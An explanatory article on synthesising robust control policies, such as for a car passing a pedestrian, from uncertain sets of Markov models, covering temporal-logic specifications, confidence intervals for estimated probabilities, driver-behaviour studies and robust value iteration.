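# Synthesising a safe policy for an agent that has only an uncertain model of a human or other agent

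## What is the problem, and what is it made of?

Robust policy synthesis means automatically constructing a decision rule for a machine that must do its job safely around people or other machines whose behaviour its designers cannot predict. The designers supply a requirement, the probability with which the machine must meet it, and a set of models of how the others might behave. An algorithm then looks for a single rule that meets the requirement with at least that probability under every model in the set.

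A small example shows most of the difficulty. A car has to reach the end of a road without hitting a pedestrian who is walking on the pavement. The car can see where the pedestrian is, but not whether they mean to cross. *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli, 2012) divides the road into nine cells, c0 to c8. The car starts in c0 and has to reach c8, and the pedestrian starts in c1. At every step the car either brakes or accelerates, and both move at the same time. The car is the agent, the system whose behaviour the designer chooses. The pedestrian is the other agent, which could also be a cyclist or another company's robot.

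### Models and policies

The simplest useful description of the pedestrian is a Markov chain, which has a set of states, a starting state and, for each state, fixed probabilities for the next one. Where the pedestrian goes next therefore depends only on where they are now. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli give two such chains. In one, the pedestrian intends to stay on their own side and moves only among c1, c3 and c5. In the other, they intend to cross and may also enter c2, c4 and c6, which lie on the car's path, and c7. The chains have the same starting state and differ only in their probabilities.

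The car chooses its actions, so its model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a Markov chain with actions added. In each state, the agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. When the car accelerates, it advances to the next cell on its path with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1. When it brakes, it advances with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.9.

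We can combine the car and the pedestrian into one model by using pairs of positions as the states and multiplying the probabilities. An accelerating car advances with probability 0.9, so if the pedestrian has a 0.3 chance of making some move, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Multiplying assumes that the pedestrian takes no notice of the car. Real pedestrians do notice cars, so the example is simplified in at least this respect.

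A policy, or strategy, is a rule that picks an action, or a probability distribution over actions, based on what has happened so far. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, classify policies by their use of memory and randomness. "Brake whenever the pedestrian is in the road" is memoryless because it depends only on the current state. "Brake for three steps, then accelerate unless the pedestrian is in the road" has finite memory because it needs a counter. Both are deterministic, whereas a policy that accelerates with probability one half is randomised. Memoryless deterministic policies are good enough for reaching a target in one fully known MDP, but more complicated requirements call for finite memory. Memory also helps when the pedestrian's behaviour is unknown, because the pedestrian's past steps are evidence about which chain is the true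 one.

Once the designer chooses a policy, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. A run is an infinite sequence of states in that chain, and the probability that a run begins with a given finite sequence of states is the product of the probabilities of the steps in that sequence. Suppose the car always accelerates. It needs four advances to get from c0 to c8, and it makes them without a stall with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.656. It arrives after exactly one stall with probability 4 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, about 0.262. The probability that a policy meets a requirement is the total probability of the runs that satisfy it.

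### The requirement

A requirement on whole runs is a specification, and the usual language for writing one is linear temporal logic. Its raw material is plain statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the car is in c4". Ordinary "and", "or" and "not" combine them, and temporal operators stretch them over time:

- "always A" holds if A is true at every step of the run;
- "eventually B" holds if B is true at some step;
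- "A until B" holds if B is true at some step and A is true at every step before it.

"Eventually" and "always" are both defined from "until", the only basic operator. "Eventually B" is short for "true until B", and "always A" is short for "not eventually not A". Operators can also be nested. For example, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses "always eventually kitchen" for a robot that must keep coming back to inspect a kitchen.

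Let "collision" mean that the car and the pedestrian occupy the same cell at the same step, and let "end" mean that the car is in c8. The car's specification is then

(not collision) until end.

The "until" formula fails on any run where a collision happens before the car reaches c8, and on any run where the car never reaches c8. Neither of the simpler formulas rules out both kinds of run. A car that never moved would satisfy "always not collision" as long as the pedestrian stayed out of its cell, and "eventually end" allows the car to hit the pedestrian on the way.

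How well a formula captures safety depends on how its statements are defined. Because collision here means sharing a cell, a near miss in neighbouring cells counts as safe, and so does a step in which the car and the pedestrian swap cells, even though they would have passed through each other. The requirement also ends on arrival, so a collision in c8 would not violate it. This last gap is harmless here because the pedestrian cannot enter c8 in either chain.

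### One policy for every model

The problem can now go into symbols. Find a policy π such that

min over M in 𝓜 of Pr(φ | M, π) ≥ p.

Here φ is the specification, and p is the probability the designer insists on, say 0.9. 𝓜 is the model set: all the models of the other agent that the designer refuses to rule out. M is any one of them. Pr(φ | M, π) is the probability that a run satisfies φ when the agent follows π and M is the true model. The minimum over 𝓜 is the worst-case value of π, and the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves is the max-min value. (For an infinite model set the minimum may have to be an infimum, the greatest lower bound.)

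The same condition, written with quantifiers, is that there is a π such that, for all M in 𝓜, Pr(φ | M, π) ≥ p. Reversing the quantifiers gives the much weaker condition that for every pedestrian there is a policy that works. This is of little use to a car that has to pick its policy before it knows which pedestrian it has met.

The difference appears when the car must also arrive within ten steps. In the table below, the figures for a pedestrian who stays follow from the car's own probabilities, rounded to two decimal places. The figures for a pedestrian who crosses are invented for illustration.

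| Policy | Pedestrian stays | Pedestrian crosses | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at once | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brake until the pedestrian has crossed | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Brake for three steps, then accelerate unless the pedestrian is in the road | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With p = 0.9, each of the first two policies meets the threshold for only one pedestrian, so neither solves the problem. The last policy solves it because it meets the threshold for both. In *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025) draw the general problem as a similar grid, with policies along one axis, environments along the other and a tick wherever a policy meets the threshold in an environment. The task is to find a policy with a tick for every environment.

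The designer could instead maximise the average probability of success over all pedestrians, but a good average under an arbitrary prior can conceal poor behaviour in one candidate model. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives this as the reason for the robust formulation. If 95 per cent of pedestrians stay on the pavement, accelerating at once succeeds with probability 0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.985, comfortably above the threshold, yet it still fails three times in ten when somebody crosses. The average is a reasonable objective when the designer has the 95 per cent figure and trusts it. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli treat both the averaged and the robust versions.

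Algorithms often compute a lower bound on the worst-case value rather than the value itself. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) derives a bound that holds for any realisation of the uncertainty. A policy solves the problem if its bound is at least p. If the bound is below p, the policy may still solve the problem, because its true worst-case value may be higher than the bound.

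### Chance, unknown probabilities and free choice

Three different things in the example go by the name of uncertainty, and the mathematics treats them differently.

Chance with known probabilities is the mildest kind of uncertainty. For example, if a braking car rolls forward one time in ten and the designer knows that figure, the calculation can average over the outcomes.

The designer may know that the pedestrian moves at random but not know the probabilities, in which case the calculation takes a minimum over the candidate models. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey MDPs of this kind in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They describe the minimum as the choice of an imagined opponent, called nature, who picks the worst model in the set. The set can take several forms. In an interval MDP, each transition probability lies between two bounds, such as a probability between 0.1 and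 0.4 that the pedestrian steps off the kerb. A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions, one of which is the true model throughout. Pairing the car with each of the two pedestrian chains gives a multi-environment MDP with two entries, provided the pedestrian sticks to one chain.

Two further conventions determine how much power nature has. Under static uncertainty, nature picks one model at the start and keeps it, as with a pedestrian who sticks to one destination. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature may pick again at every step, and M in the formula then stands for the whole sequence of picks. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli's worst-case problem is dynamic, so their pedestrian can change their mind halfway along the road. The second convention is whether the model set is rectangular, meaning that the choice at one state and action does not restrict the choice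 at any other. The set is not rectangular if a single unknown, such as how much of a hurry the pedestrian is in, determines the odds in both c1 and c3.

Under free choice, or nondeterminism, the pedestrian may move to any neighbouring cell, and the model assigns no probabilities to these moves. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the example of a robot working among passengers who move about freely. Free choice is the extreme case of unknown probabilities. If the model set allows every distribution over the pedestrian's next cell, and nature picks a new one at each step, then nature can always put all the probability on the worst cell, which is equivalent to choosing that cell directly. No other distribution is worse, because an average is never lower than its lowest term.

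Whether the calculation takes a maximum or a minimum over a nondeterministic choice depends on who controls that choice. The designer controls whether the car brakes or accelerates, and can pick the better option, but must be ready for any cell the pedestrian chooses, because that choice is uncontrollable. Heck and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a toy problem about a beetle on a small grid of coloured tiles. The direction the beetle takes on each colour is a controllable parameter. Its starting cell, one of three, is uncontrollable, so a single assignment of directions to colours has to bring the beetle to its target from all three. When two parties make choices as the run unfolds, the model becomes a stochastic game, which is an MDP with more than one player. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) models the uncontrollable parts of an environment in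 this way.

Who controls the choices also separates checking from synthesis. Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider a robot on a grid and the property "the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8". Verifying the property means showing that it holds under all the robot's policies, while synthesis means finding one policy under which it holds. Checking a given policy against a set of models lies between these two tasks, because the agent's choices are fixed and only the other agent's remain open. For the car, if each pedestrian keeps to one chain, this means computing one probability per chain and taking the smaller. Synthesis has to search the possible policies. On a road nine cells long, the car has a real choice in four cells and the pedestrian can be in seven, which gives 2²⁸, or about 268 million, memoryless deterministic policies. Practical methods avoid trying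 each one, mostly by working backwards from the goal state by state.

### Where the problem came from

The oldest field this problem draws on is reactive synthesis, the construction of programs that interact with their environment indefinitely. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, dates it to 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method to derive a circuit from a logical specification of its inputs and outputs. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game in which the environment picks inputs and the system picks outputs. A winning strategy for the system is a correct implementation. Amir Pnueli's introduction of temporal logic as a specification language revived interest in the problem in the 1980s.

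This tradition usually uses no probabilities and treats the environment as a pure adversary. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) calls this adversarial view a "bold abstraction" of reality, since an environment, such as a pedestrian trying not to be hit, usually has a goal other than making the system fail.

Operations research arrived at worst-case planning by starting with probabilities and then treating them as uncertain. In 1973, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* offered a max-min formulation, an optimistic max-max one and a Bayesian one. In 1994, *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* described the unknown probabilities by linear inequalities, which can express both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes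 with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave the practical motive, which is that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and estimates of these are often far from accurate.

Probabilistic model checking connected temporal logic with probability. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that randomised algorithms were correct. For a long time it was typically used to check finished systems. They describe a clear shift in recent years towards synthesising policies from a specification, most visibly in robotics. In one project they cite, mobile robots ran in offices and care homes, and a model checker inside the control software recomputed their policies as the map changed.

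Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli drew on all of this work. Earlier methods for MDPs with temporal-logic specifications assumed a fully known model, and purely adversarial methods guarded against so much that they could produce an overcautious policy or none at all. Work on uncertain MDPs maximised worst-case reward rather than the worst-case probability of satisfying a formula. The research communities have still not fully merged. Suilen and colleagues observe that several of the main algorithms for robust MDPs were developed in artificial intelligence, while the more mature software for running them, in model checkers such as PRISM and Storm, comes from formal verification and is less well known outside that field.

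## Where does the set of models come from?

In the crossing example, the designer had two ready-made chains for the pedestrian. In practice, someone has to build the set of models from a theory of how people behave, records of what they did, or both. The form of the set matters as much as its numbers, because the form determines which errors can occur together in the worst case.

### Ways to write the set down

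The simplest set is a short list of types, each with a complete model. A list works well when people fall into distinct types. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, surveys models of people who work beside robots and mentions one with a naive and an experienced version. A list has nothing between its entries, so a pedestrian who starts to cross and then turns back may match neither chain. Lists are also generally not rectangular, because nature's choice of the crossing pedestrian, for example, fixes the probabilities in c1, c3 and every other state.

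In an interval MDP, the set contains every distribution whose probabilities lie within their bounds and add up to one. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) say in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* that intervals are the most common way to express the uncertainty in an MDP estimated from data. These sets are rectangular, so the worst-case distribution can be chosen separately in each state.

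A third form puts a single margin around the whole distribution, measured by L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Suppose the estimates for a pedestrian's next move are 0.4 for walking on, 0.3 for stepping into the road, 0.2 for standing still and 0.1 for turning back. An L1 ball of radius 0.2 contains every distribution within that distance of the estimate. Since probabilities must sum to 1, any increase requires an equal decrease elsewhere, so nature can shift at most 0.1 of probability in total. Suilen and colleagues explain that the worst case for the agent is a shift from its best outcomes to its worst one. Intervals of plus or minus 0.1 around each estimate are looser, because they let nature raise two of the probabilities by 0.1 and lower the other two by 0.1, which is an L1 distance of 0.4.

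A parametric family uses a few unknown numbers to determine many probabilities. One example is the model of a noisily rational person, who tends to choose the better action but sometimes errs. If Q(s, a) measures how good action a looks to the person in state s, the probability of choosing a is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where β is the degree of rationality. Suppose a pedestrian values staying on the pavement one unit more than crossing. The pedestrian then crosses with probability 1/(1 + e^β), which is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3. If the designer knows only that β lies between 1 and 3, the set of models contains one for each value in that range.

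*Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) converts a driver model into a Markov chain. The driver model is built in ACT-R, a psychological theory of perception, memory and action in the form of a computer program. A driver behind another car pulls out to overtake with probability e^(−αt), where t is the gap in seconds and α is a number that one could fit to a population of drivers. If α lies between 0.5 and 1, the probability of pulling out is between 0.37 and 0.61 at a gap of one second, and between 0.14 and 0.37 at two seconds. If the designer keeps only those two intervals, the set of models also allows 0.61 at one second combined with 0.14 at two. No driver in the original family behaves like that, because the α that gives 0.61 at one second gives 0.37 at two. Replacing the family with intervals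 therefore makes the set rectangular, but also larger.

Finally, a designer who has no grounds for assigning probabilities may list the moves that a cyclist, say, could make. Such a list can also come from a probabilistic model. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) keeps only the human actions that are sufficiently likely under the model and then treats them all alike. With a threshold of 0.1, the method assumes that a pedestrian with a 0.12 probability of stepping into the road could do so at any time step, and that one with a 0.08 probability could not. The threshold does not depend on how much harm the discarded action would do.

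### From counts to intervals

Suppose observers record 100 occasions on which a pedestrian in c1 could have crossed, and the pedestrian crossed on 30 of them. The estimated probability is 0.3, and the remaining question is how wide an interval to put around it. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits the chance that the average of n independent observations lies far from the true value. To be wrong with probability at most δ, the interval must extend on each side of the estimate by

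√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the half-width is √(ln 40 / 200), or about 0.136, so the interval runs from 0.164 to 0.436. The confidence level means that if the observers repeated the exercise many times, at least 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true probability.

A realistic model has many unknown probabilities, and a single wrong interval puts the true model outside the set. With fifty 95 per cent intervals, two or three could be wrong on average. If the errors were independent and each interval failed exactly one time in twenty, all fifty would be right with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. The standard remedy is the union bound, by which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. That sum is at most 0.05 if each of the fifty intervals fails with probability at most 0.05/50 = 0.001. The half-width then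 becomes √(ln 2000 / 200), about 0.195, and the interval runs from 0.105 to 0.495.

The union bound holds even when the failures are dependent, which matters because the probabilities of a pedestrian's various next moves are all estimated from the same observations. It also widens the intervals fairly little, since the half-width depends on δ only through the square root of a logarithm. About 206 observations per interval instead of 100 would restore the original width, and a thousand intervals with 100 observations each would need a half-width of only 0.23. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that a state with only two possible successors needs only one interval, because the second probability is one minus the first.

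Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded quantity, so it gives wider intervals than necessary for yes-or-no counts. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the largest crossing probability that gives at least a δ/2 chance of 30 or fewer crossings in 100, and its lower end is the smallest that gives at least a δ/2 chance of 30 or more. The table compares the two methods.

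| Crossings in 100 observations | Intervals that must all hold | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.164 to 0.436 | 0.212 to 0.400 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.105 to 0.495 | 0.164 to 0.467 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.136 | 0 to 0.036 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 to 0.195 | 0 to 0.073 |

The gain is largest for rare behaviour, which is often dangerous. Meggendorfer and colleagues combined better intervals with shortcuts that exploit the structure of the MDP, which reduced the number of observations needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

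All these figures depend on how the observers collected the data. The observations must be independent, so 100 people who follow one another across the road provide less information than 100 who decide alone. They must also come from one fixed distribution. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's inequality does not apply if the underlying model may shift during learning. Pooling every visit to c1 assumes the Markov property, that the pedestrian's next move does not depend on how they got there. The designer must also know which moves are possible, or at least a lower limit on the probability of any possible move, because no finite record can rule out a sufficiently rare move.

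The number of observations must not depend on the results either. Suppose the observers recompute the interval after every ten pedestrians and stop as soon as its upper end falls below 0.4. Each recomputation is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, but the 95 per cent guarantee covers only one. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found this error in most of the earlier methods that alternate between sampling and computing, which invalidates those methods' proofs of correctness. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which hold at all sample sizes at once. Their tool needed on average a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

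### Drivers as sets of Markov chains

In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues built model sets of this kind for human drivers. They used convex Markov chains, in which each state has a convex set of possible transition distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, as intervals and L1 balls do.

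Several people drove four courses in a car simulator, which produced more than an hour of data. A phone application distracted them for part of the time by prompting them to answer calls and texts, and a Kinect camera tracked their arms. A clustering algorithm sorted the recorded moments into 50 kinds of road situation and then into three kinds of posture within each, which made 150 clusters. For each cluster, the researchers fed the steering recorded in the 1.2 seconds after each moment into a simple model of a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour, which gave a set of possible paths. They used the shares of paths that ended in the left lane, in the right lane and off the road as the estimated transition probabilities. They then linked clusters to model a longer drive through a right turn and a left turn.

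They then built two kinds of set around the estimates. The first was the interval from CL × p to (2 − CL) × p, where p is the estimate and CL is what they called the confidence level. At a level of 0.95, an estimate of 0.3 gets an interval from 0.285 to 0.315, whether it is based on ten paths or ten thousand. Raising the level narrows this interval, whereas it would widen a real confidence interval. The level is therefore a measure of trust in the measurements, not of how often the interval contains the true value. The second was a likelihood set, which contains every distribution that explains the recorded counts nearly as well as the best-fitting one. In their formula, this set also shrinks as the level rises.

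For each driver, the researchers computed the highest and lowest probability of events such as leaving the road. When they ignored the uncertainty in the estimates, the highest probability of leaving the road was much lower, which they considered potentially too optimistic. Using the intervals raised it substantially, perhaps too far, and using the likelihood set gave a value in between. Distracted driving was more dangerous at every level from 60 to 99 per cent. Among the three drivers they reported, an obstacle in the road always increased the danger, but one driver often ended up in the left lane and another hardly braked.

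Sadigh and colleagues checked models of drivers but did not synthesise a policy for a car. They also had only one hour of data for 150 clusters, an average of 24 seconds each, and an interval that ignores the number of observations cannot reflect how little data that is.

Later driver models differ in how much structure the designer imposes. Jung, Senanayake and Kochenderfer contrast black-box models, which are expressive but hard to interpret, with white-box models, whose simple rules can prevent undesirable outcomes but miss the variability of human behaviour. They combine rules with learning from data in a grey-box model.

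Other researchers have dropped the probabilities and learned only which moves a driver might make. In *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019) used 556 recorded approaches to a traffic light in Ann Arbor, Michigan. From three-second stretches of driving, their method learns the lowest and highest acceleration that a human driver might choose next. The lowest matters most to a car following behind, because it represents the hardest braking. Without such a model, the designer might have to assume the hardest braking that is physically possible. Real records contain no examples of what people would never do, so the researchers used software to find drives that break common norms, such as crawling towards a light that has been green for some time. A classifier then learned the boundary between these drives and the recorded ones.

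In *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) learned a similar boundary for drivers' reactions to a car changing lanes, and required it to include every reaction in the data. They also proved a limit on how many new reactions the boundary can miss. By their formula, the simplest version, with ten features and 1,000 independent recordings, has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing more than 3 per cent of new reactions. However, successive moments of one lane change are not independent, so 1,000 snapshots from a few drives would support a much weaker claim.

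### Memory, differences and change

Real people may violate the sampling assumptions. Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested several of these assumptions in *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*. They showed 206 licensed drivers images of two journeys in a self-driving car. On a highway, another car cuts in dangerously. In a suburb, the car slows down for no visible reason until a school comes into view. After each of three scenes, participants chose what they would do, and the researchers sorted the answers into Normal, Alert and Takeover states. Because participants were responding to pictures, their choices are only indirect evidence about driving.

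Of the 57 people who were in Alert after the first highway scene, 25 moved to Takeover in the second, an estimated probability of 0.44. The published chains contain only point estimates like this one. Hoeffding's 95 per cent interval for it would run from 0.26 to 0.62. None of the 18 or so people who had already taken over went back to Normal, so the chain gives that move a probability of zero, but the Clopper–Pearson interval extends up to 0.19.

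The tests showed signs of memory on the highway, where a chain that also used the previous state fitted the data significantly better (p = 0.027), but not in the suburb. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) had earlier listed the Markov property among the questionable assumptions in driver modelling. A designer can restore the property by including the previous state in the current one, but three states then become nine, with fewer observations of each.

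Behaviour also changed between scenes. In both journeys, the transition probabilities from the first scene to the second differed from those from the second to the third. The surprise comes in the second scene, so a designer could account for some of this change by making "another car has just cut in" part of the state. Slow drift, such as pedestrians growing bolder as they get used to driverless cars, is harder to handle. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses intervals that can widen again when new observations conflict with old ones. However, Meggendorfer and colleagues note that such intervals have no Hoeffding-style guarantee.

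Differences between people cause a subtler problem. Tanevska and colleagues found a difference between men and women, but the evidence is weak because the p-value was 0.043 and the test was one of many. Individuals can differ far more. Suppose that 30 of the 100 pedestrians always cross at the first opportunity and the other 70 never cross. Hoeffding's interval is still 0.164 to 0.436, which is correct for the crowd as a whole, but each pedestrian's own crossing probability is either 0 or 1. A chain with a crossing probability of 0.3 gives a 34 per cent chance that a pedestrian stays on the pavement for three steps in a row, when the true chance for a randomly chosen pedestrian is 70 per cent. The chain also underestimates how likely the 30 are to cross, and even the interval's upper bound of 0.436 is far below their true probability of 1.

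A list of two types would describe this crowd correctly, but when the types are unknown or too numerous to list, the designer can treat each individual as a draw from a population. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, do this for a drone that meets different weather every day. They sample many days, learn separate intervals for each, and bound the probability that the policy will do worse than a stated level on a new day. The designer could sample pedestrians instead of days, but would have to watch each one for long enough to learn their intervals, which is seldom possible with strangers on a street.

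### Too small or too large

If the set is too small, the true model may lie outside it, and the worst-case value is then no longer a lower bound on the policy's performance. Nobody can detect this from the calculation alone. Leaving out human error is one way to make the set too small. Askarpour found that many formal models of people omit mistakes, and argues that nobody can foresee everything a person might do.

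A set that is too large makes the designer reject good policies. Suppose that 100 observations include no crossings, and that a policy for driving past the pedestrian succeeds unless the pedestrian crosses at either of two time steps. If the crossing probability at each step is q, the policy succeeds with probability (1 − q)². With the Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.036, the worst-case value is 0.93, and the policy meets a threshold of 0.9. With Hoeffding's bound of 0.136, the value is 0.75, and the designer has to reject the policy. If q is really 0.03, the policy succeeds 94 per cent of the time, and rejecting it makes the car wait unnecessarily. But if a school opens nearby and q rises to 0.1, the success rate falls to 81 per cent, and a designer who relied on the narrower interval has accepted a policy that no longer meets the threshold.

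More data would settle the choice between the two bounds, but it cannot correct a set of models that has the wrong form. In the crowd where 30 per cent always cross and the rest never do, 10,000 observations would shrink Hoeffding's interval to between about 0.286 and 0.314, which is even further from the true crossing probability of either type of pedestrian, 1 or 0.

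## How is a policy computed if behaviour may change at every step?

A policy is easiest to compute under dynamic uncertainty, where the pedestrian may follow a different model from the set at every step. Nothing the pedestrian did earlier then limits what they may do now, so the worst that can still happen depends only on the current state. An algorithm can therefore start from the states in which the agent has succeeded and work backwards.

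The method first combines the agent and the model set into a single model, then adds a record of the run's progress towards meeting the specification. Next, it finds the states from which the agent can be certain of success. Finally, it computes the highest probability of reaching those states that the agent can guarantee whatever nature does.

### Combining the models and the specification

The first step pairs the car's cell with the pedestrian's, as before, but leaves open which chain the pedestrian follows. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli call the result an adversarial MDP. The probabilities of the next state now depend on the agent's action and on the chain that nature picks for that one step after seeing the action. Suppose the car accelerates out of c0 while the pedestrian is close enough to step into c2. The probability of a collision in c2 is 0.9 times the crossing chain's probability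 of a move to c2 if nature picks that chain, and zero if it picks the other.

In both chains the pedestrian ignores the car, but nature can choose between the chains based on what the car does. It may pick the crossing chain when the car accelerates and the staying chain when the car brakes. The worst-case pedestrian therefore acts like someone who watches the car and steps out at the worst moment, as far as the chains' probabilities allow.

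The second step turns the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run step by step. The automaton for the car's specification, (not collision) until end, has three states, "in progress", "succeeded" and "failed". It starts in "in progress", moves to "succeeded" when the car enters c8 or to "failed" if a collision comes earlier, and then stays there. Combining the automaton's state with the positions of the car and pedestrian gives what is known in model checking as the product, with states such as "car in c4, pedestrian in c3, in progress". The requirement on whole runs is now a requirement to reach a product state marked "succeeded".

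The automaton also supplies memory. Suppose a robot has to visit a kitchen and then a charger, and both lie off the same corridor. To choose which way to turn, the robot needs both its position in the corridor and the automaton's state, which records whether it has visited the kitchen. A policy that is memoryless on the product is therefore a finite-memory policy for the robot.

Some specifications never finish, such as the inspecting robot's "always eventually kitchen". For these, Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli use a Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs of state sets, H and K. It accepts an infinite run if, for at least one pair, the run visits H only finitely often and K infinitely often. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton instead, to make the computation more efficient. In its models, an action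 leads with known probabilities to sets of states, and nature picks the state within the set.

The third step finds the states from which the agent can secure success. For the car these are the product states marked "succeeded". For the inspecting robot they form accepting end components. An end component is a group of states with some permitted actions in each. If the robot takes only those actions, then whatever nature does, the run never leaves the group and the robot can get from any state in it to any other. The component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from H and at least one from K. Once inside, the robot takes the permitted actions in rotation and visits every state of the group infinitely often with probability 1. If some model in the set lets a person block the kitchen door for good, the kitchen and the corridor outside it do not belong to the same component.

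Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli show that the highest worst-case probability of meeting the specification equals the highest worst-case probability of reaching one of these components. For every specification in linear temporal logic, the final problem is therefore to reach a set of target states.

### Working backwards

The fourth step is robust value iteration. It gives every target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, and then repeatedly updates the states outside the target by the rule

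V(s) = max over a of min over P of Σ P(s′) V(s′).

Here a ranges over the agent's actions in state s, P ranges over the distributions the model set allows after a in s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. After k rounds, V(s) is the highest probability of reaching a target within k steps that the agent can guarantee from s. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli prove that these values never fall between rounds and converge to the max-min value. They also prove that it makes no difference whether the two sides choose turn by turn or the agent and then nature each fix a complete plan before the run begins.

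The rule takes a separate minimum for every state and action, whereas the original problem takes a single minimum over whole models. Rectangularity makes the two equivalent. A model set is rectangular if it is a Cartesian product, meaning that each state and action has its own set of allowed distributions and the model set contains every way of picking one distribution from each. Julien Grand-Clément (2026) explains why this works in two steps in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*. First, the expected next value after an action in a given state depends only on the distribution for that state and action. Second, the set contains the model formed by choosing the worst distribution for each state and action separately, so this single model is the worst one everywhere at once.

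Without rectangularity, the second part can fail because the separate minima may combine into a model that the designer had ruled out. An example is the driver described earlier who pulls out as often as the boldest driver at a gap of one second and as rarely as the most timid at two. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that rectangular sets are the only ones for which this state-by-state approach works with every possible reward. Other sets need different and usually harder methods.

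The remaining step is to compute the inner minimum, and for intervals a short sorting procedure does this. For example, accelerating might lead to one of three states: a collision (current value 0), a car still level with the pedestrian (0.8) or a car safely past (1).

| Next state | Value | Allowed probability | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
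| Level with the pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Safely past | 1 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Expected value | | | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The procedure, which Suilen and colleagues set out in full, sorts the next states from the lowest value to the highest and gives each one its lower bound. The lower bounds add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to assign. The collision comes first and takes 0.15, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.2. The next state could take 0.3 but gets the remaining 0.2, which brings it to 0.5. The last state stays at its lower bound of 0.3. The worst-case expected value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.70. No allowed distribution gives a lower value, because that would require moving probability from a better state to a worse one, and the collision is already at its upper bound while the best state is at its lower bound.

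To find the best case, the procedure sorts the states from highest value to lowest. The state worth 1 gets 0.3 of the spare probability and the state worth 0.8 gets the remaining 0.05, so the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.88. With an L1 ball of radius 0.2 around estimates of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the worst case moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the collision, which lowers the expected value from 0.81 to 0.71.

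Taking the minimum can change what the car does. If braking had a secure value of 0.75, robust value iteration would have the car brake, because accelerating has a secure value of only 0.70. A designer who trusted the estimates would have it accelerate, because the estimated value of accelerating is 0.81.

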